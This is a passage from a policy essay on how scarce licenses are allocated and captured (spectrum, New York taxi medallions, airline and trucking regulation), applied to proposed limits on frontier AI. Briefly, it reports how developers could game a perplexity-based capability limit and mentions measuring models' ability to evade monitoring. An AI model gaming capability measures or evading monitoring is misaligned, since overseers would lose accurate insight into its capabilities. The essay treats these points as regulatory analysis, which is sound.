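Auctions decide who first gets a license, but someone else may later have a better use for it. Television shows how slowly spectrum can move to a new use. As the Cato Institute pointed out, a television license allowed its holder to provide only television, even if the same frequencies would have been more valuable for mobile phones. In the auction that ended in 2017, the government paid broadcasters about $10 billion to give up spectrum that most of them or their predecessors had received for free.

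Short licenses make it easier to replace the holder, but they discourage investment. *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses* (Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang) discusses an FCC plan for three-year licenses. Telephone companies said three years was too short to recover the cost of some equipment, and the FCC later extended the term to ten years. *Depreciating Licenses* (Weyl and Zhang, 2022) proposes a compromise in which a license has no fixed end date but becomes costly to keep if somebody else could use it better.

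1. The government sells the license at an auction.
2. Every year, the holder announces a price at which it would sell.
3. It pays the government a fixed percentage of that price.
4. Any qualified buyer can then take over the license by paying the holder the announced price.

Naming a higher price makes a holder less likely to lose the license for too little, but it also raises the fee. Suppose a license is worth $100 million to its holder, and one possible buyer appears each year. The license is worth between $20 million and $120 million to that buyer, with every value in that range equally likely. Without a fee, the holder does best by asking for $110 million, and so turns away a buyer to whom the license is worth $105 million. With a fee of 20 percent of the named price, the holder does best by asking for exactly $100 million.

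The fee also takes part of the return on any improvement that makes the license more valuable. An improvement that earns $1 million a year forever is worth $12.5 million at 8 percent interest. A yearly fee on that added value makes the improvement worth less to the holder, just as a yearly risk of losing the license would in the earlier price formula.

| Yearly fee | Price the holder announces (millions) | Chance of turning away a better user | Value of the improvement to the holder (millions) |
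|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $110 | 10% | $12.5 |
| 5% | $107.5 | 7.5% | $7.7 |
| 10% | $105 | 5% | $5.6 |
| 20% | $100 | 0% | $3.6 |

In this example, a fee high enough to make the holder state an honest price would cut the incentive to invest by more than two-thirds. A lower fee protects investment, but licenses change hands less often. It can still work better than a fixed term. Under a 15-year license with no renewal, the improvement is worth about $8.6 million to the holder in the first year but only $0.9 million in the last. With a 5 percent fee, it is worth $7.7 million every year.

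### AI releases and the return of the hearing

The comparative hearing is the closest of these methods to the White House's unpublished process for clearing new models in 2026, because both rely on officials' judgment. But the FCC published its criteria and gave reasons that a court could reject. Both systems risk political influence over content. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers in return for permission to release the model. It gives no example, but a secret demand would leave little evidence.

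Giving one company a television channel in Miami after a hearing meant refusing everybody else. Approving GPT-5.6 did not require officials to reject a competitor's model, so Tullock's formula doesn't apply directly to release approvals. It would apply if officials could review only a few models at a time and developers competed to go first, or if companies lobbied for a limited number of places as trusted partners.

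### When a safety limit becomes a quota

The limits now under discussion could create scarcity on purpose. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits for the whole industry (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) could exceed what people can do. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

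Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The limits would be close to a standards license if each developer could pass them once its own safeguards were good enough. If everyone had to wait for the science of monitoring AI to improve, even the safest developer would have to stop, as it would under a quota.

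A quota of this kind would not necessarily produce a medallion. Under a common ceiling on capability, one developer could reach the ceiling without stopping another from reaching it, so there would be nothing to allocate. The current leaders might even lose rent as slower competitors caught up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, which would not have to be allocated either. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

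Limits on inputs can favor the largest companies even when every company faces the same percentage. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests, as one option, requiring developers to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5 percent for everything else. A developer with a million chips could then use 50,000 of them to build better models, while one with 100,000 chips could use 5,000. California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would similarly limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers can devote to recursive self-improvement, and the state would adjust the limits every quarter (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026).

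A rule for each company may also fail to control the total danger. Lifland and colleagues would eventually prefer a limit on risk, and give the example of less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month. If five companies were at that limit and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be nearly 5 percent a month and about 45 percent over a year. So there can be a safety reason to limit the industry as a whole, even when every company meets the standard. The government has a fixed total to divide among qualified developers only if it sets an industry-wide limit. The draft SAFE AI Act would let officials limit inputs, which could lead to such a system if they set a national total instead of a separate limit for each company.

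### Kaplan's objections to perplexity

Any limit on capability needs a way to measure it, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, pretraining loss, which measures the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for doing tasks well.

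Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He praises the proposal and publishes Anthropic's loss figures, but argues that a limit based on loss would have serious drawbacks.

His first objection is that loss misses everything a model learns in the second stage. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his figures for OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set at GPT-4's level would have held back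 very little of the progress made in that time. Pachocki had listed this weakness himself and wanted to use other measurements alongside perplexity.

Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily make their scores look worse without making their models less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing one, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that, but subtler changes to the training data, or to how a model divides text into pieces, would be harder to judge. Mowshowitz notes that such differences already make it hard to compare scores from different companies.

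The third objection is that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Fishery managers in Alaska had a similar problem. When they shortened the halibut season, crews raced to catch more fish per day, and by the early 1990s the season lasted only a few days a year.

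Developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Larsen and colleagues worry that unused discoveries would then pile up, and that thieves could steal them or a company could use them all at once when the limit rose. They still favor the proposal, because even a temporary delay gains time and outside auditors could improve the rules.

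Kaplan would also measure the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. His employer competes with OpenAI and has its own pacing plan to promote, but the figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 are a strong reason not to rely on loss alone. The danger for allocation is that a company with a scarce permit for one kind of training could use another kind to get around the limit.

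### Dividing a fixed amount of AI development

If the government capped total frontier training each year, and qualified developers wanted to do more than the cap allowed, it could divide the total among them in several ways.

| Method | Who gets the rent | What developers have a reason to do | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official choice | The winners | Lobby officials | Favoritism |
| Grandfathering | Existing developers | Grow before the date that fixes their shares | Newcomers have to buy their way in, if they can |
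| Lottery | The winners, or the government if it charges for entry | Enter through many companies | A weak developer may win, or sell to a strong one |
| Auction | Mostly the government | Raise money and bid | The richest or least careful developer may win |
| Depreciating license | Mostly the government, partly through yearly fees | Announce a price close to the license's value to them | Less investment, and forced sales |

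Grandfathering is the easiest to introduce, because the companies with the most to lose would be the least likely to object. But it could set off the race that the limit is supposed to prevent. If Congress spent a year debating whether to base each developer's share on its computing power, developers would have a year to buy more chips, much as Indian manufacturers had reason to build factories they didn't need. Basing the shares on figures from before the debate began would avoid this, but it would shut out any company founded since.

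A lottery is a poor way to allocate permits for large training runs. The government would have to stop one owner from entering through a dozen companies, and if winners could sell their permits, the richest developers would probably end up with them. A lottery would work better for a smaller decision, such as which of several qualified developers a busy auditor examines first. Nobody could lobby for a better place in the queue, and the prize would be too small to attract many fake applicants.

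An auction among developers that have already passed a safety review would waste less than lobbying, and the public would get most of the rent. Bidders should have to pay in full before they start training, given what happened with NextWave. But there are only about five large developers, so they might quietly agree to divide the permits, or the richest might buy most of them to keep rivals out. The FCC faced the second problem with mobile spectrum, and until 2003 it limited how much one company could hold in an area.

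Depreciating licenses would make it more expensive to hold an unused permit, but they suit training runs poorly. A rival could buy the permit at the announced price halfway through a run that had already cost billions of dollars. To prevent that, the developer would have to announce a very high price and pay a large fee. A permit that expired at the end of each run would produce turnover more simply, since models go out of date within months. Depreciating licenses make more sense for operating a large data center, which takes years to pay for itself and which another developer could use. Even then, the buyer would have to pass the same safety review before taking over, or a careless company could bypass the regulator by paying the announced price.

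## How license holders influence regulators and resist reform

No matter how a government hands out scarce licenses, the holders would lose money if it issued more. Raising the cap in the hypothetical taxi market from 8 million rides to 9 million would help far more people than it hurt, but it would cost medallion holders $7 million a year. New York added no medallions for half a century.

### A few owners against half a million riders

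The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose the invented city has 400 medallion holders and 500,000 riders. The higher cap would cost the average holder $17,500 a year and benefit the average rider by $8.50. A holder will hire a lawyer and sit through hearings to avoid that loss. Few riders will learn about the hearings, and those who stay home still get the cheaper fares if others win.

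Holders can also leave the campaigning to one another, but this matters less in a small group, especially if one member is much bigger than the rest. A fleet with a quarter of the medallions would lose $1.75 million a year, so it could pay for a $1 million campaign by itself and still come out ahead. Frontier AI is an extreme case, since any one of its largest developers could fund a campaign alone.

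George Stigler took from Olson the conclusion that compact groups of producers organize better than consumers (ProMarket, 2021). In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. An industry may want cash from the state, control over who enters, limits on rival products, or fixed prices. Oil import quotas cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, although the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. In Stigler's view, refiners preferred the quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery.

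He tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-distance freight to them. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Nationally, limits were higher where farmers had more trucks, where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances, and where more of the roads were good. Those three factors explained half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But good roads can also bear heavier trucks, so concern for the public interest would explain part of the pattern equally well.

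Stigler also noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The oil quotas let the smallest refiners import 11.4 percent of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8 percent. AI licensing may therefore favor the biggest companies less than some people expect, and the FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on them.

### Why officials stop short of a monopoly

Regulators often impose requirements that an industry doesn't want. For example, they made American railroads keep running passenger trains that lost money. Sam Peltzman explained this by treating officials as vote-seekers who take some of the producers' profit and spend it on selected customers. Gary Becker added that each further restriction costs the losers more for every dollar the winners gain, so opposition grows. *Summary of the Papers* (Baily 1989) sets out both arguments, and the invented taxi market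 illustrates them.

| Cap lowered (million rides) | Holders gain (millions) | Riders and drivers lose (millions) | Loss per dollar gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 9 | $9 | $9.5 | $1.06 |
| 9 to 8 | $7 | $8.5 | $1.21 |
| 8 to 7 | $5 | $7.5 | $1.50 |
| 7 to 6 | $3 | $6.5 | $2.17 |
| 6 to 5 | $1 | $5.5 | $5.50 |

Suppose holders are organized well enough that officials care as much about $1 of theirs as about $1.40 of anyone else's. Officials will then lower the cap to 8 million rides, although holders would prefer 5 million. If riders organized and the $1.40 fell to $1.10, officials would set the cap at 9 million.

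Becker's argument also implies that regulation is most likely where the market is failing, because officials can then help producers without hurting everyone else very much. If so, a license that protects incumbents will often address a real danger too, and incumbents may have shaped the license even when there is good evidence of the danger.

### The million-dollar medallion

Many programs that seem designed to help an industry leave its members no better off than anyone else. Tullock (1975) explained in *The Transitional Gains Trap* that the gains went to the people who were in the industry when the program began. Later members paid for the program's benefits when they bought their way in, but they would still lose heavily if it ended.

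Suppose a driver pays $1 million for a medallion that earns a rent of $50,000 a year. The rent grows by 3 percent a year, and the same money would earn 8 percent elsewhere. In the first year, the driver gets $50,000 in rent and $30,000 from the medallion's rise in value. Another investment would have earned the same $80,000, so the cap on medallions gives this driver nothing extra. The windfall went to earlier owners, who may have retired or died.

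If the city then abolishes the cap, the medallion becomes worthless. A driver who put 20 percent down on a $1 million medallion loses $200,000 in savings and still owes the bank $800,000. Repeal is hard to defend as fair, even when the city as a whole would gain, because it ruins drivers who never received the windfall and takes nothing from the people who did.

The trap also gives owners a reason to keep spending on politics. Defeating a repeal bill with a 2 percent chance of passing would be worth up to $20,000 to the owner of a $1 million medallion, or about $265 million across New York's 13,237 medallions. *Transitional gains and rent extraction* (Holcombe 2019) connects the trap with rent extraction, in which politicians profit by threatening to take a privilege away.

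Some later buyers earned more than a normal return. The Manhattan Institute applies Tullock's argument to New York, but it also reports that medallion prices rose more than 2,700 percent between 1975 and 2013, compared with a 1,675 percent return on the Dow Jones index. The argument fits people who bought near the price peak much better than people who bought in the 1970s.

If AI licensing were repealed, the loss would fall on shareholders who had bought at a price that included the license rent. Most would own other investments, so they would attract less sympathy than a driver whose retirement depended on one medallion. They would also be better organized, because the company could lobby for all of them.

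### Forty years without a new major airline

Congress created a federal airline regulator in 1938, soon known as the Civil Aeronautics Board, and gave certificates to the airlines already flying. Stigler pointed out in 1971 that the board had not allowed any new trunk line, or major carrier, to start since 1938, and it still had allowed none when Congress deregulated the industry in 1978.

Competition among the airlines reduced what the protection was worth to them. Because the board also controlled fares, airlines competed by adding flights, and the average share of seats they filled fell from 63 percent in the 1950s to 48 percent in the early 1970s. Peltzman estimated that regulation had been worth about 10 percent of revenue to the companies and their workers until the late 1960s, and that the companies' gains had disappeared by 1978. He thought the loss of those gains explained why regulation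 ended.

Two other experts, Roger Noll and Michael Levine, disagreed, saying that the payoff from airline regulation had been rising. Most of the big airlines fought deregulation, although United, the largest, came to support it. The airlines' resistance supports Noll and Levine's view, since companies have little reason to defend a privilege that no longer pays.

Trucking is even harder for Peltzman to explain. The Interstate Commerce Commission limited entry and usually turned down applicants who would hurt existing carriers. Baily reports that union truckers earned over 30 percent more than they otherwise would have, and that the gap was growing. The Teamsters union and the American Trucking Associations strongly opposed deregulation, according to Econlib's *Trucking Deregulation*. Congress passed deregulation in 1980 anyway, without compensating companies that had paid for operating rights.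 On Tullock's argument, those companies should have been very hard to defeat.

*Planes, Trains, and . . . Trucks* concludes that interest-group theory explains the deregulation of railroads and air cargo, where the companies wanted it, but not that of passenger airlines or trucking.

### How the reformers won

In *Revisionism Revised?*, Levine (1981) proposed instead that narrow groups can mislead Congress for a while because voters pay little attention, but that the resulting mistakes tend to become public and Congress then corrects them. Airline regulation was an unusually easy mistake to explain. The federal board did not control airlines that flew within a single state, and some of those in California and Texas charged about half as much as federally regulated airlines did for similar trips. Senator Edward Kennedy publicized the difference in hearings in 1975. In *What caused airline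 deregulation*, McDonnell describes a similar account by the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, in which industries captured the agencies but politicians used hearings to expose them.

Before Congress changed the law, Presidents Ford and Carter also appointed supporters of competition to the trucking commission, and in 1977 Carter put the economist Alfred Kahn in charge of the airline board. The new regulators began loosening the rules under the existing statutes, so defeating a bill, the license holders' best strategy, would no longer have preserved the old system.

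The airline reformers' main advantage would be harder to reproduce for AI. If a foreign developer sold a similar model at half the price, customers would see what an American license cost them, but they would have no comparable way to see the accidents it had prevented. A license that did a lot of good could therefore lose political support, and a useless one could survive if there were no unlicensed competitor for comparison.

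### New York's green cabs

Mayor Edward Koch tried and failed to add taxis in the mid-1980s, and his successor, David Dinkins, also tried. Schaller and Gilbert show that medallion owners did much less to defend their market by improving service than by opposing new taxis. By 1990–91, 38 percent of New Yorkers traveling from Manhattan to LaGuardia Airport took a booked car and 35 percent took a taxi. Passengers liked the booked cars' flat fares and trusted their drivers to find the way. Medallion owners could have reduced overcharging or taught taxi drivers the airport routes, but they did neither.

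Medallion owners fought harder in 2011, when Mayor Michael Bloomberg proposed a new kind of cab for neighborhoods that yellow taxis rarely served. About 95 percent of yellow-cab pickups were at the airports or in Manhattan south of 96th Street. A state law allowed up to 18,000 green cabs to answer street hails in the other boroughs and northern Manhattan, but not at the airports or in the rest of Manhattan.

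Owners and lenders sued even though the law excluded central Manhattan, their best market. They won in a lower court in 2012, but New York's highest court unanimously upheld the law in June 2013. Medallion prices help explain why they sued. If buyers thought green cabs would reduce medallion rents by just 2 percent, owners would lose about $20,000 on each $1 million medallion. Peltzman's theory would also predict the exclusion of central Manhattan, since it let the law give residents of the other boroughs more cabs at little cost to owners.

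The law also let the city sell up to 2,000 more medallions. The city expected the sales to raise about $1 billion, so it too had a reason to keep medallion prices high.

### Paying holders to leave

A government can escape Tullock's trap by buying out the holders. In the invented taxi market, removing the cap of 8 million rides would bring riders and drivers $18 million a year and cost holders $16 million. The city could compensate holders in full, but that would use up eight-ninths of the gain.

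In 2004 Congress bought out the tobacco quotas that had limited how much each U.S. farm could sell since the 1930s. Many quota owners had stopped farming and leased their quotas to growers. Congress promised owners $7 a pound and growers $3 a pound, spread over ten years, and charged tobacco companies for nearly all of the roughly $10 billion cost. At 8 percent interest, $7 paid in ten equal yearly installments is worth about $4.70 at the start. The government had already cut quotas by about half since 1997 as demand fell, so owners were giving up a shrinking asset.

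Australian states paid taxi owners after ride-hailing entered the market. New South Wales first paid A$20,000 per license, for up to two licenses per owner. In 2022 it agreed to pay another A$150,000 for each license in Sydney. Licenses there had once sold for more than A$400,000, so someone who bought at the peak still lost more than half the price. A levy on taxi and ride-hailing trips covered much of the cost of these payments.

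Promising compensation in advance can make a later buyout more expensive. If the $1 million medallion carried a 5 percent yearly risk of repeal without payment, it would sell for only $500,000 under the earlier price formula. A promise of full compensation would remove that risk and raise the price to $1 million, doubling what the city would eventually pay. A government that wants to be able to change an AI license should therefore say from the start that it will not pay for lost rents.

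### What it takes to prove capture

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article now closely tied to it. Stigler thought researchers could infer a regulation's real purpose from who gained and who lost. Noll objected that every regulation redistributes money, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one.

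Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard, under which a claim of capture should do three things:

1. It should say what policy would serve the public interest, in terms specific enough that someone could show them to be wrong.
2. It should show that policy moved away from that and toward what the industry wanted.
3. It should show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

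In 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to side with the railroads more and more as it aged. His letter is evidence only of what one lawyer predicted, and the commission's later decisions would have to show whether he was right. Scholars have nonetheless quoted it ever since as evidence of regulatory capture.

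Carpenter and Moss consider the airline board the case that comes closest to meeting their standard, but even there they find it hard to show that the industry caused the policy. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls their definition exceptionally demanding, mainly because people disagree about the public interest. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, since companies rarely write down an intention to harm the public. That is a serious drawback, but a looser standard would treat almost any profitable license as a sign of capture.

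Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new one. An industry can also use its influence to weaken rules or their enforcement, which they call corrosive capture. They think that most of the plausible recent cases are corrosive. This kind of capture may be the more important risk for AI.

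### What seventeen experts expected

In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei conducted 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society about how companies influence American policy. None of them worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Wei showed each of them a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports the results.

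| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Presenting regulation as a way to lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on academic research | 10 | Funding university labs, or giving them computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details about a model or its training data |
| Status | 7 | Treating people who build AI as the only real experts |
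| Influence on the media | 7 | Shaping what the public and officials read |

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, and one of them doubted that regulatory barriers mattered when a single training run could cost billions of dollars. This is the reverse of what happened with taxis, where owners wanted more regulation of everyone else.

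The numbers count how many interviews raised a channel, not how much effect it had. Seventeen people is a small sample, the prepared table may have influenced their answers, and the United States had no general-purpose AI rules in force to capture. Most interviewees did not think capture had happened. The interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which shows how hard it would be to agree on the first part of Carpenter and Moss's standard.

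California's SB 1047 shows why capture is hard to prove. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, had no shutdown requirement. The companies lobbied openly and policy changed in the direction they wanted, which is good evidence for much of the second and third parts of the standard. But some academics and members of Congress also opposed SB 1047, and people still disagree about whether it would have served the public. The veto could have been corrosive capture or a reasonable decision that the companies also favored.

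### The money on both sides

Only four of the people interviewed in early 2024 called donations and gifts an important channel of influence. Since then, AI companies and their investors have become major political donors. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees that wants light federal rules in place of state ones. It had raised about $125 million by the end of the year. Meta created its own committees to support state candidates friendly to AI.

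In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor stronger AI safeguards. The donation was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had already raised.

Lobbying has grown too. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million, though Meta's lobbying covered many subjects besides AI. These are small amounts for companies of this size, and the official totals leave out much of what the interviewees described, such as research funding and informal contacts.

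The companies' positions on binding rules range from endorsement to opposition. Anthropic said the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead of imposing its own requirements. Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that helps developers comply with the AI Act, while Meta refused. In the United States, the bigger spenders have mostly tried to limit regulation, which fits the interviewees' fears better than the idea that the industry is spending money to get a licensing system that protects it.

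### Sued for supporting a slowdown

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

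American antitrust law gives companies more freedom to lobby for a restriction than to agree on one in private. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled on a publicity campaign that railroads had run against trucking companies, partly to stop Pennsylvania from allowing heavier trucks. The court held that antitrust law did not prohibit a campaign to influence legislation, even if the railroads wanted to destroy their competitors. AI companies can therefore lobby together for a license that would shut out rivals. They would face much greater legal risk if they agreed among themselves to delay their models, even for safety reasons.

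The subscribers will probably need more evidence than similar speeches to show that the companies had an agreement. Their lawsuit still illustrates an awkward feature of the law, which gives clearer protection to companies that jointly seek a government quota than to companies that jointly slow down on their own.

### When a company asks for regulation

People usually suspect that a company asks for licensing to keep competitors out. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench its biggest companies. Dickinson would rely mostly on general law, such as lawsuits for harm. In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety regulation is especially vulnerable to capture.

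The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explains how leading AI developers could turn licensing to their advantage without anyone lying about safety. It uses Bruce Yandle's "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited because legal sellers had to close. In AI, safety advocates would be the Baptists and the leading developers the bootleggers. Public fear makes strict rules popular, and the officials who write the rules depend on the companies for technical knowledge. The developers have a motive to limit competition, which is intense, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023.

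A self-interested developer could gain from supporting licensing even if it probably wouldn't keep a rival out. In the earlier entry model, each of five firms in a $100 billion market makes $4 billion a year before fixed costs. With one fewer rival, each of the remaining four makes $6.25 billion. If a license cost each firm $100 million, a firm that expected to survive would therefore gain on average from supporting it, even if the license had only a 5 percent chance of excluding a rival.

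That calculation makes self-interest plausible for almost any large developer, so it proves little about a particular one. R Street shows a motive and a possible method but doesn't identify a rule that a developer obtained this way, so its argument falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard. R Street prefers private governance and cites credit rating agencies as a model, but their record before 2008 makes them a poor one.

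OpenAI's behavior does not fit a simple plan to block competitors very well. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, but *Time* reported the next month that OpenAI had pressed European officials to weaken the AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", although OpenAI was by then a much bigger incumbent with more to protect. The company has sought lighter rules for itself more consistently than heavier rules for its rivals. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies support regulation much more in public than in private.

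Anthropic has a better claim to sincerity, because it has supported specific bills that many other companies opposed. But one interviewee suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to spend more. SB 53 fits this pattern, since it requires developers to publish a safety framework and Anthropic already did. The law is a weak barrier to newcomers, though, because its main requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one is stronger evidence of sincerity, because it slows Anthropic's own work and binds nobody else.

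Most of these companies probably have both moral and financial motives, and even a sincere moral motive can do harm. A developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals has a moral reason, as well as a financial one, to want them kept out. If a license kept them out, the developer's later shareholders would have reason to defend it even if the danger proved smaller than the founders had feared.

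## How license systems lose their value and force

New York's medallion owners defeated most attempts to add taxis, but their medallions still lost about 90 percent of their value after 2014. The medallion system remained in place, but riders had begun using ride-hailing apps, and lenders had stopped financing buyers at the old prices.

A license can lose its value through bypass, repeal or a credit bust. In a bypass, someone supplies the same service in a way the licensing rules don't cover. Repeal ends the restriction by law. In a credit bust, lenders who had financed purchases at high prices stop lending, and the license's price falls even if it earns as much as before. New York had a bypass and a credit bust at the same time, so people still disagree about which one ruined the owners.

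### A falling price with the same rent

The medallion in the earlier price example earned a rent of $60,000 a year and sold for $1.2 million, because buyers saw no risk that it would become worthless. If they came to see a 20 percent chance of that each year, the formula would divide the rent by 0.25 instead of 0.05, and the price would drop to $240,000.

The medallion still rents for $60,000 this year, and an owner without debts can keep collecting rent. But an owner who borrowed the full $1.2 million now owes five times what the medallion would sell for.

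### The license Uber already qualified for

A medallion gave a taxi the exclusive right to pick up people who hailed it on the street. Cars that customers called in advance had a different license, as The New York Sun's *Taxi Medallions Fetch a Record $600,000 Each* mentioned before Uber existed. The distinction protected taxis well while calling a car meant phoning a dispatcher and waiting, but phone apps made calling a car almost as easy as hailing a taxi.

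Uber came to New York in May 2011. Its cars and drivers used the existing for-hire licenses, which had no cap. According to Bagchi, a court in Queens ruled in September 2015 that for-hire cars could accept "electronic hails". The City Council rejected a cap on ride-hailing cars that year and passed one in 2018, seven years after Uber's arrival.

Medallion owners had spent decades guarding against more medallions. Uber didn't need any.

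### How drivers came to owe so much

Medallion lending had changed long before Uber arrived. Rosenthal (2019) found in an investigation for The New York Times that buyers once made a large down payment and repaid the loan within five to ten years. In the 2000s lenders began accepting smaller down payments, and by 2013 many buyers put down nothing. Some loans ran for as long as 50 years. Others required only interest payments, which left the debt unchanged. On almost every loan Rosenthal reviewed, the interest rate could rise to as much as 24 percent if the borrower had not repaid the loan within three years, so most borrowers had to refinance and pay new fees.

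Rising prices made loans against medallions look safe. Owners could borrow more each time the price went up, and many used the money for houses or college. Evgeny Freidman, who owned a large fleet, said he had deliberately overpaid at city auctions because a higher price made his other medallions worth more.

About 4,000 drivers bought medallions between 2002 and 2014. One of them, Mohammed Hoque, made about $30,000 in the year he agreed to buy a $1 million medallion. His loan payments took $5,000 of the $6,400 a month he could earn as an owner. By early 2019 he had paid about $400,000 and still owed $915,000.

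### The city as seller

New York City both regulated the taxi trade and made money from it. Facing a $3.8 billion budget gap, Mayor Bloomberg began selling 1,000 new medallions, and the city held 16 auctions between 2004 and 2014. Under Bloomberg and his successor, Bill de Blasio, the city collected more than $855 million from selling medallions and taxing private sales.

The city advertised medallions on television and radio to attract bidders, and in one ad described them as "better than the stock market". For a time, its website also listed average prices 13 percent higher than the real ones. Andrew Murstein, whose company lent to medallion buyers, said in 2011 that the city was "more or less" the industry's partner, because it wanted the highest possible prices.

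Gary Roth, an analyst at the Taxi and Limousine Commission, warned in a 2010 report that drivers were taking loans they couldn't afford. The commission's chairman told Rosenthal he never saw the report. Buyers also had to file forms explaining how they were paying, but nobody at the commission analyzed them. By 2019, 40 percent of the people who bought medallions at the city's February 2014 auction had filed for bankruptcy.

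Federal regulators also helped the lending grow. The National Credit Union Administration, which supervises and insures credit unions, exempted medallion loans from a rule requiring a down payment of at least 20 percent. In 2017 and 2018 it closed or merged several credit unions that specialized in these loans. Their failures cost the national credit union insurance fund more than $750 million, so credit unions that had made no medallion loans helped pay for the losses.

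### Eleven years of prices

The figures below mix yearly averages, monthly averages and individual sales, so small differences between them mean little.

| Date | New York medallion price |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $948,000 (average, independent) |
| 2015 | $724,000 (average, independent) |
| 2016 | $557,000 (average, independent) |
| March 2017 | $241,000 (one sale) |
| January 2018 | $175,000 to $199,000 (one auction) |
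| May 2021 | $79,000 (average) |
| May 2022 | $137,000 (average) |
| Late 2024 | about $90,000 |
| October 2025 | about $115,000 |

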